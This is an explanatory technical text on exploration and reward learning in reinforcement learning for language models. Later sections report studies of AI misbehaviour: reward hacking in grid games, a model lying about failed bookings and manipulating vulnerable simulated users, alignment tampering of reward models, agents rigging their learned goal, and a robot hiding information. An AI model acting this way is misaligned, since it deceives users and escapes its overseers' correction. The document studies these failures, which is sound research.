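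A simplified calculation shows how fast this can go. Let $r$ be the distance between the model's parameters and the target's. Suppose that coverage worsens with distance as $C = e^{2r}$, where $C = 1$ is perfect, and that training on $n$ comparisons brings the distance to $\sqrt{C/n}$. The model starts at a distance of 5, so $C$ is about 22,000. With 5,500 comparisons of the current model's answers per round, the distance shrinks to 2.0, then 0.10, then 0.015, using 16,500 comparisons in total. A learner trained only on the starting model's answers keeps the initial $C$ and needs about 99 million comparisons to get as close.

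The rounds have to be large enough for the process to start improving. With 500 comparisons per round, the formula gives a distance of 6.6 after the first round, which is worse than at the start.

In the full theory, $C$ is the worst coverage of any policy within a distance $R$ of the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the distance from the target that the learner has to reach. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons needed are

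$$n_{offline} \ge \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{on\text{-}policy} \approx \max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C \ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}$$

The factor that multiplies coverage thus grows with $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, that is about 4.6 instead of 10,000. The total amount of data doesn't shrink as much, because the on-policy requirement also includes a separate term, $R^2/\varepsilon^2$. If the starting model already covers the target well, this term can be as large as the whole offline requirement, and on-policy training then has no guaranteed advantage.

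The proof assumes that the judge is unbiased and follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With a biased judge, the language model would converge to the judge's preferences. The proof also assumes that, in both the trained policy and the target policy, the logarithm of each answer's probability changes linearly with a known set of features. Real networks don't have this form, although the theory may still describe roughly what happens in them. The offline figure is a worst case for learners whose recorded answers all come from the starting model.

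Kim and colleagues also describe a method that does not depend on coverage. Half the data comes from the current model and half from a fixed mixture of prompts and answers, which the designer calculates in advance to be as informative as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the amount of data needed grows with the number of features instead of with $C$. This is deliberate exploration, but as proposed it requires a separate calculation over the possible answers to every prompt.

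Their experimental results match the theory's main prediction. On a summarisation task, a small model that trained for five rounds on its own answers kept improving, while one that trained five times on the first round's answers soon stopped improving and then got worse. In a chat test against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, Llama-3-8B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, started at 32.0%. Off-policy training raised it to 41.3%. On-policy training raised it to only 39.8% after the first round, but to 45.4% after the third.

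On-policy training can still go wrong over many rounds, for example if each round measures drift from the previous round's model instead of from the starting model. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and the best policy would prefer one by 2 to 1. If each round doubles the odds, they reach 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds. The model then maximises the reward but no longer matches the preferences it was meant to learn. REBEL, which measures drift from the previous round's model, peaked at 43.8% in the chat test after three rounds and fell to 42.9% after five.

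### When recorded answers work better

Fresh answers aren't always the better choice. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models for one round on either kind of data, with the same judge for both. The table gives their win rates on the same chat test, again adjusted for length:

| Model | Before training | After recorded answers | After its own answers |
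|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Training Llama-3 on its own answers was three times as effective as training it on recorded ones. For Zephyr, training on its own answers was only 0.4 times as effective, and for Phi-2 it made the model worse. The best order for Zephyr was recorded answers first, then its own. After a first round on recorded answers, a second round on its own answers added 12.5 points, while another round on recorded answers added 3.0.

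Sun and colleagues explain this by two stages of training. A model that knows little about the preferences needs varied answers to learn from, and later it benefits more from high-quality answers close to its own. This fits Kim and colleagues' theory. Their offline result assumes that the recorded answers come from the starting model, and they note that answers from another model have their own coverage. In Sun and colleagues' test, other models wrote the recorded answers. Those answers can cover the target better than a weak model's own, because a weak model may rarely write anything good. Once the model has improved, its own answers become more useful.

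### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests, so nobody has to compare answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes several answers to a problem, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

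If all eight answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, at least one of the eight is right 57% of the time, but if the chance is one in 10,000, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a right answer. At those odds, the model is much like the random player at the combination lock, except that it starts with some idea of which moves are sensible.

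The base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, supplies that idea. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures how much the base model helps by $C_{cov}$, a version of the coverage ratio from offline learning that compares whole answers. $C_{cov}$ is the largest factor by which the best policy's probability for an answer exceeds the base model's. The best policy is again the one that takes the penalty for drift into account. If this policy gives a certain answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million tries, $C_{cov}$ is at least 500,000, which is roughly how many samples from the base model it takes to come across such an answer by chance.

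On-policy DPO can need about that many rewards in the worst case. Foster and colleagues call this "passive exploration" because the model generates its own data without seeking out unfamiliar answers. A version with an exploration bonus needs far fewer rewards, and the number doesn't depend on the base model's coverage. Needing fewer rewards matters when each one requires a person's time or a long calculation.

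The bonus doesn't remove the need for computation, however. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm that gets its answers by sampling from such models must draw at least about

$$\min\left\{C_{cov},\; e^{R_{max}/\beta}\right\}$$

samples, where $R_{max}$ is the largest possible reward. Clever exploration can therefore reduce how many answers someone has to check, but not how many the computer has to generate. Their own algorithm keeps both numbers manageable if the base model has good coverage. It uses the base model to narrow the search and spends extra computation on choosing which answers to check. Changing only the training loss can't achieve the same guarantee in a reasonable time.

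Exploring step by step can help further, under stronger assumptions. If an answer has 20 steps and the base model is half as likely as the best policy to take each one, the ratio of their probabilities is $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the whole answer but only 2 for each step. An algorithm that can go back to a partly written answer and try different continuations therefore has a much easier task.

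Since training can reinforce only what a model tries, a model able to choose its explorations might influence what training makes of it.

### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of answers that it depends on. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_{y} \pi(y) \log_2 \pi(y)$$

A model that uses ten approaches equally often has an entropy of 3.3 bits. If it uses one approach 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1%, its entropy is 0.7 bits. Researchers call it *entropy collapse* when entropy falls so far that the model hardly tries anything new.

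This can happen even if several approaches are equally good. Suppose a model solves a problem by approach A 40% of the time and by approach B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. A and B earn the same reward, but the model tries A four times as often, so A gets four times as much reinforcement. One large step of the simplest training rule raises A to about 50% and B to only 11%. The gap grows with further steps, and B may eventually become too rare to appear in training.

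However, falling entropy isn't always bad, because a model that stops making mistakes also becomes more predictable. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two models on mathematics problems with six versions of this kind of training. The versions that kept the most entropy weren't consistently the most accurate. One version, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but the larger model trained with it solved 71% of a standard set of problems. Wrong answers generally had higher entropy than right ones, so some of the entropy that disappears comes from errors.

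Yu and colleagues also counted the different methods the models used in their correct solutions. This number fell to some extent in every trained model for which they could report it. Such a count is a better warning sign than total entropy. However, they ran each version only once per model, so small differences between versions mean little.

In one of their runs, the larger model's accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as it began to write until it reached the length limit without giving a final answer. Almost every answer in a group was then wrong, so the rewards provided little information that could help the model recover its accuracy.

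In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) found that such training mostly changed a model's choices where it had been undecided. In 32 mathematics solutions, the 5% of tokens about which the base model had been least certain accounted for half of the total change in probability. Verma advises against stopping a run just because entropy is falling. If scores on new problems are still rising, the model is probably settling on good solutions. If they have stalled, it may be losing variety without getting better at the task.

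### Does reinforcement learning only sharpen a model?

If training mostly makes a model choose more consistently among answers the base model could already give, it might never teach the model to solve anything new. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, this is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries.

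Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Its average success rate on a single try rises from 5% to 50%, but its average pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 tries succeeds, falls from 96% to 50%. Researchers use the term "sharpening" for this kind of training effect, where the model becomes more reliable but can solve a narrower range of problems.

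According to Yu and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning mainly made models better at finding solutions that the base model could already reach. They also found that the base model could solve more problems than the trained model when both were given many tries.

Verma reached the same conclusion with Qwen3-14B and 30 mathematics problems. Training raised the score for a single try by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The trained model solved none of the problems that the base model had failed to solve. The drop in pass@64 is a difference of one problem, from 20 to 19, which could easily be luck, since a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will more often than not fail it in all 64 tries. The result is some evidence that this training run added nothing new, but hardly evidence that the model lost anything. Verma also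 stresses that much longer training on more varied tasks might give a different result.

Results differ for agents that use tools. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a certain film's director. Within 64 tries per question, the base model solved 77. After reinforcement learning it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. A copy trained to imitate expert solutions to the same training problems solved 73.

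The evidence for an improvement over the imitator is stronger than the evidence for an improvement over the base model. The model trained by reinforcement solved nine questions that the imitator missed and missed only one that the imitator solved. If differences in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. Compared with the base model, it gained five questions and lost one. A split that uneven would occur 22% of the time, so the difference could well be chance. The imitator's searches were also much less varied, with an average of 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the model trained by reinforcement.

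On a single try, the base model scored slightly higher than the trained model, with 36.3% against 33.5%. This is odd, because the training rewards a right answer on each try. Zhai and colleagues interpret the result as the trained model giving up reliability for a wider range. They also added an exploration bonus for finding new documents, but that model gained only four questions and lost three. Their analysis suggests that reinforcement learning mostly shifted probability between strategies the base model already had, much as in the mathematics studies.

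*KARL* (2026), from Databricks, reports a larger effect in a model trained to search through documents. Each round of training used a large batch of the model's earlier attempts, so the data were slightly off-policy. On a biomedical report-writing task, training raised the best score among $k$ attempts at every $k$ from 1 to 16. After three rounds, the model's best of two attempts scored higher on average than the base model's best of 16. If training had only sharpened the model, the gain should have faded as $k$ grew.

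In a second search task, the researchers also looked at the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained model solved 37.2% of these at least once, though none had been used in its training. It still solved, at least once, every question that the base model had always solved. Some of the gain must be luck, since a model that can solve a question 2% of the time has a 72% chance of failing all 16 attempts. The base model would solve some of these questions if it were run again. Still, *KARL* gives better evidence than the study by Zhai and colleagues that training widens the range of questions a model can solve, because the gains are so much larger than the losses.

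Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "possible". A language model that samples its tokens at random gives almost every possible answer some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense training can't make any answer newly possible. The practical question is whether an answer turns up within a feasible number of tries.

Sharpening each step of a task can make the whole task newly solvable in this practical sense. Suppose a task has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It then completes the task on average once in 1,024 tries, and has a 6% chance of completing it at least once in 64 tries. If training raises its success rate at each step to 90%, it completes the task 35% of the time and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 64 tries. This may be one reason why studies of agents, which have to get many steps right, find more signs of expansion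 than studies of short mathematics problems. The model could also go on to learn from tasks that were too hard at the start, because it now sometimes gets a reward for them.

AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, so a system as a whole can go well beyond what people had recorded. But such systems combine reinforcement learning with stronger base models, long searches and automatic checking, and their discoveries don't show how much each contributed.

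## Learning the goal itself while acting on it

In most of the cases so far, the learner's rewards came from a source such as the squares of a board, a game's score or a program that checks answers. Without such a source, the learner has to work out the goal from what people do or say. The learner that watched a person turn left at (3,1) had to do this, and it couldn't tell whether the person's penalty for each step was 0.04 or 0.01.

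### Inferring rewards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with observed behaviour, assumes that it is the best possible or close to it, and looks for the rewards that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the rewards $R$ exactly when, for every action $a$,

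$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, and $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ hold the transition probabilities for following the policy and for taking action $a$. The expression $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ solves the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, so it lists the value of each state under that policy. The condition therefore means that, in every state, no other action gives a higher average next-state value than the policy's action.

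There are always many reward functions that meet this condition. If every reward is 0, all behaviour is equally good, so any policy fits. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which policies are best. Adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change this either in a task that never ends, but it does on the board, because trials end there. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives the learner a single answer, which may be wrong.

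Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what stays ambiguous about a reward function even with unlimited data. One kind of ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, this is like paying someone 5 to enter a room and charging them 5 to leave it. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, so this ambiguity is harmless if the learner only needs to act well.

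Another kind of ambiguity can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time. A reward of 1 for either outcome and a reward of 1.25 for success alone both average 1, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the action later succeeds only half the time, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 0.625. Skalse and colleagues prove that this ambiguity can lead a learner to assign practically any average reward to an action whose results have changed. Learned rewards are therefore safest in the environment where the learner inferred them.

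A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. A perfect judge's choices show only which of two outcomes is better. If a judge picks the better one 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model also implies that the difference in utility is one point. But this inference works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern exactly, and Skalse and colleagues note that real demonstrations rarely do.

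### Asking and arranging tests

A learner that can act can ask what the person would do at an informative square, such as (3,2), instead of waiting for the walker to reach it. The answer shows whether the penalty is 0.04 or 0.01. According to *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), most earlier active methods worked this way, by requesting demonstrations in particular states.

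The learner can also change the surroundings. In Amin and Singh's example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Square y may also be rewarding, but the person's behavior in this maze wouldn't show it, because the person can pass through y on the way to x. If the learner moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most four, the person goes to y. The learner now knows that y is rewarding and has some idea of how it compares with x.

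If the learner can build any environment, it needs very few rounds of tests. It first offers the person choices between pairs of states, which eliminates half the candidates for the best state in each round, and finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If the person is indifferent at $\alpha = 0.3$, the state's reward is 70% of the way from worst to best. Each round can test all these states at once and halve the uncertainty about each reward. With 100 states, 24 rounds are enough to find every reward to within 0.1% of the range.

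Such control is unrealistic, so Amin and Singh also tested learners that could only place walls in a 10 by 10 grid with rewards of up to 10. Even with the best method that used a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated reward averaged more than 5. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also found that watching the same person act in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity.

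### A person who teaches

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as they would if nothing were learning from them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with this. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could learn to want coffee itself, when it should learn to bring them coffee. Second, someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot badly, because they never show it where the spare beans are.

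They proposed a game for a person and a robot, now often called an *assistance game*. Only the person knows the goal, written as a parameter $\theta$. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward, which depends on $\theta$. Both therefore gain when the robot learns $\theta$, which gives the person a reason to teach the robot.

Their example concerns paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The person first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ = 0.49, so staples are slightly better:

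| What the person makes | Person's items are worth | What the robot then makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then conclude that staples are much better, because people who strongly prefer staples also make two. If the expert makes one of each instead, they give up 0.02 but gain about 4 overall. In the best solution, the expert makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

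Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot that learned where to go on a map by watching one demonstration. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot performed better after demonstrations designed to teach than after expert ones. In one case, the expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas.

The best solution assumes that the two players agree on their policies in advance, and it is hard to compute. Most early work considered about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackled a game with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a method that is exact for a class of games in which one step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For games that repeat $T$ times, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues,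 2026) guarantees about 63% of the reward of the best joint plan, minus a loss of order $T^{3/4}$. It also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that a robot that shares a person's goal can sometimes serve that goal better by hiding information from them. For example, someone who can see that one of two dishes has gone cold will choose the other, so their choice reveals nothing about their taste. If the robot hides the temperatures, the choice reveals which dish they like. The robot no longer has this reason to hide information if the person can tell it what they prefer.

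### When the learner can choose its goal

In the assistance game, $\theta$ is fixed before play begins, and the robot's actions cannot change it. Many practical systems instead define the goal as whatever the learning process produces. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show what can go wrong when an agent acts on such a goal while still learning it.

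In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets 10 if its goal is banking and 1 if its goal is medicine. Whether the child can exploit this depends on what it believes about its parents:

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
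|---|---|---|---|
| The parents always agree, on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent answers independently, with equal probability for either career | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and either parent can reveal it. If they answer independently, the child can't improve its chances by choosing whom to ask, but the choice can still affect the outcome. For example, if the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on whom it asks. If the child knows this in advance, it can choose its goal by choosing a parent. It can then get 10 by asking its mother, without learning anything.

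To define these properties, let $\mu$ be the true environment, here the pair of answers the parents would give, and let $\xi$ be the agent's beliefs about $\mu$ at the start. A complete history $h_n$ records everything the agent did and saw. The learning process $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ of each reward function $R$ after that history. The process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some rule $\eta$ that assigns goals to environments, such that

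$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

The environment determines the right goal, and the history only provides evidence about the environment. The example with independent parents fails this test. If either parent's answer settles the question, banking must be right in every family where the mother would say "banker," and medicine must be right in every family where the father would say "doctor." These rules contradict each other in a family where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor."

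A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the goal it will end up with on average. Let $e_\rho(h_n)$ be the average of the possible reward functions after history $h_n$, weighted by their probabilities. For every partial history $h_m$, the sum

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

must then be the same for every policy $\pi$. With independent parents, it is half banking and half medicine whomever the child asks.

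Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can press a button that swaps the goals, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. A white win and a black win are each still the goal half the time, so the process is unriggable. But it's much easier to lose on purpose than to win, so the agent presses the button.

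Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same average goals and therefore the same best behaviour. For independent parents, the uninfluenceable process makes the goal an equal mix of the two careers when the parents disagree, and 1.5 times banking minus half of medicine when both would answer "banker". After the mother answers "banker", the average of these two cases is exactly banking, as before. An agent that can't influence its goal may still have the wrong one, so the theorem doesn't solve the chess player's problem, and the equivalent process leads it to press the same button.

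A riggable process can also lead an agent to give up reward needlessly. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 9 points as a banker are better than 1 as a doctor. But asking the father and becoming a banker anyway would have been 1 point better by either standard. An agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

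### The goal it would have learned

Their remedy is to base the goal on something the agent can't affect. An agent told to maximise whatever someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the note itself. That doesn't help if the agent is told to maximise what the person *would have written* had nobody switched it on, because its own note contains no information about that.

In general, the designer picks a default policy $\pi$ and defines the goal as what the agent would have learned by following it:

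$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

This makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent has to work out what would have happened if it had followed the default policy, though it doesn't have to follow it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the remedy on a small grid. The agent starts between its parents, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies to the north and a stethoscope to the south. Picking up the money is worth 10 if banking is the goal, and picking up the stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is. Each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives each career half weight. The default policy was to go straight to the mother, so her answer counted as the correct goal. The table shows what agents trained with Q-learning did and what they earned by that standard:

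| Parents | Ordinary agent | Reward | Counterfactual agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
| Always agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

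In the first row, the ordinary agent asks a question whose answer is always the same, because banking becomes its goal only if it asks. In the second, it avoids asking because the answer would lower its score, and by its own calculation it earns 4.9. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and expects to earn 5.2.

The experiment favours the counterfactual agent because it defines the correct goal as the one that agent pursues. If the father had been right, asking the mother would have been the mistake. So the remedy stops the agent from choosing its own goal, but someone still has to choose a good default policy.

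### What the argument assumes

The agent in these examples scores each plan by the goal it will have at the end. The theory also assumes that the agent knows how likely each answer is and how the answer will change its goal. But the agents on the grid learned to avoid awkward questions by trial and error, without needing to plan. They did need many repeated episodes in which the learned goal supplied the reward.

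An agent could instead judge every plan by its current estimate of the goal. On the grid, it would start with half weight on each career and take the money at once, because visiting a parent would only add steps. It would have no reason to rig a parent's answer, but it would also have no reason to ask for one.

A better reply is to treat answers as evidence about a fixed goal, as in the assistance game. If the mother answers "banker" whatever the right career is, her answer is not evidence, and the agent gains nothing by asking her. But the designer then has to specify in advance how people's answers depend on what they want, and a mistake could mislead the agent in a way nobody could correct. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make one uninfluenceable, designers would have to settle a great deal beforehand,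 including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

There may also be no fixed goal to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores −100 by his preferences at the time, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up these scores over three or more steps will therefore convert him. A system that sticks to Bob's initial preferences won't convert him, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. All either encourage unwanted influence or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice.

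### Evidence from language models

Recent experiments with language models support parts of this argument, though few test it directly. A system can exploit a badly designed reward even if it has no goal to learn. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models small grid games with fixed rewards that didn't quite match the designer's intention. In a boat race, GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off the same square to collect its reward instead of finishing laps. Training smaller models on the rewards widened the gap between the score and the intended result. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration, because the models were good enough at the start to settle on a high-scoring habit before they found the intended behaviour. Rigging can't explain these failures, since the rewards were fixed.

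When people supply the rewards, a model can learn to influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on ratings from simulated users. It learned to report failed bookings as successful, since users couldn't see the error and rated honest reports poorly. When only 2% of users in a therapy setting rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and treated everyone else properly. The training method explored only by random sampling, which again suggests that a system doesn't need to plan to exploit its feedback. Filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. However, the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues had designed some of them to reward bad behaviour.

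*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) describes the closest match to a riggable process. In preference training, the model often writes the answers that people compare, so it influences the reward model that later trains it. Hahm and colleagues built a model that tended to include the word "AI" in its better answers but not in its worse ones. Another model, standing in for human judges, ranked the answers by quality. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. The reward model learned to favour the word itself, although the judge slightly preferred answers without it when quality was equal. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

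Only part of that rise comes from a changed goal. Reward models that had never seen the tampered comparisons, and did not favor the word, still picked answers containing it because those answers were better. To measure the effect of the corrupted reward alone, Hahm and colleagues used the tampered comparisons to train two ordinary models, whose good answers had no special link to the word. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other, so the corrupted reward did have an effect of its own, but apparently one much smaller than the full rise.

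Two reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features limited the share to 59% and 67%, but answer quality also improved much less. None of this required the model to detect that it was in training or to pursue a particular goal. Hahm and colleagues had deliberately linked the word to quality, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever creates such a link.

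## Exploration that cannot be undone

The explorers described so far could always try again. A bandit agent can go back to an arm it has neglected, and an agent that falls into the bad exit on the board gets a new trial. Most guarantees for exploration assume that someone resets the agent after each episode, or that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning the agent can eventually get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. In an ergodic environment, an agent can try everything and make up the loss later.

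A robot that falls down a staircase may not be able to continue exploring. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) points out that most physical systems would break before they had explored a reasonable amount. A *trap* is a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. Whether a state is a trap can depend on whether help is available. In an example from *When to Ask for Help* (2022), a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach. The arm can't continue its task by itself, but it can call a person to put the object back.

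### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to choose between two unlabelled doors and can never come back. Behind one door it gets a reward of 1 on every step, and behind the other it gets nothing. An agent with no prior knowledge picks the right door half the time, so over a million steps it expects to lose 500,000, half the reward available. No exploration rule helps, because the agent can't try one door and then switch to the other. If it can ask someone who knows the doors, a single answer removes the expected loss.

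Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They note that some theorists avoid it by comparing the agent only with the best policy from the agent's current state. All actions behind the bad door are equally worthless, so by this standard an agent there is acting perfectly. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what a mentor would have earned from where the agent originally started. The agent behind the bad door then has almost the largest regret possible.

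### Why a thorough explorer ends badly

Even the more forgiving standard can be dangerous to aim for, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove. They call an agent with policy $\pi$ *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \right] = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

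Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the agent's expected discounted reward from then on, and $V^*_\nu$ is the most any agent could expect from the same position. The values are scaled so that 1 means receiving the maximum reward forever. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its probabilities. Computable environments include those that never repeat a state and those whose rules change over time. A *weakly* asymptotically optimal agent only needs the gap between $V^*_\nu$ and $V^\pi_\nu$, averaged over time, to shrink to zero.

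This definition forces an agent to keep trying everything. Suppose an agent stops pulling a lever for good after ten pulls, although it keeps getting the chance. There is another computable world that behaves identically for the first ten pulls but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so it never makes the eleventh pull in the second world either, and it stays below the optimum there forever. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world therefore has to pull the lever again. The same reasoning applies after any number of pulls, and to any computable plan, however long.

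The proof relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption, that no course of action in the real environment has a value that approaches 1. Otherwise the agent might already be getting nearly the maximum reward forever and have nothing to gain from the lever. The known asymptotically optimal agents, one of which uses Thompson sampling, keep trying everything even without this assumption.

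It follows that, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is inaccessible if, from some point on, the agent never again gets a recognisable opportunity to bring it about with at least some fixed probability. For example, if a plan destroys the agent with probability at least $\epsilon$ each time, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon$ = 0.1%, this bound is 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.7% after 5,000. An agent that keeps trying will therefore destroy itself with probability 1, unless it loses the ability to do so.

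Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power before it had no opportunity left to destroy itself. The word doesn't fit a chess program, which can't destroy itself but isn't incapacitated in the ordinary sense. The result is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, since opportunities for destruction may keep arising, but not regularly.

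One objection is that the theorem concerns infinite time and gives no date for the disaster, so a designer who needs ten safe years learns little from it. It also covers only agents that have to succeed in every computable world, including one where the eleventh pull of the lever opens the gates of heaven. A designer who knows how the lever works can rule that world out and build an agent that stops pulling. Cohen and colleagues chose such a general setting to understand advanced agents in the real world, which isn't a small Markov decision process.

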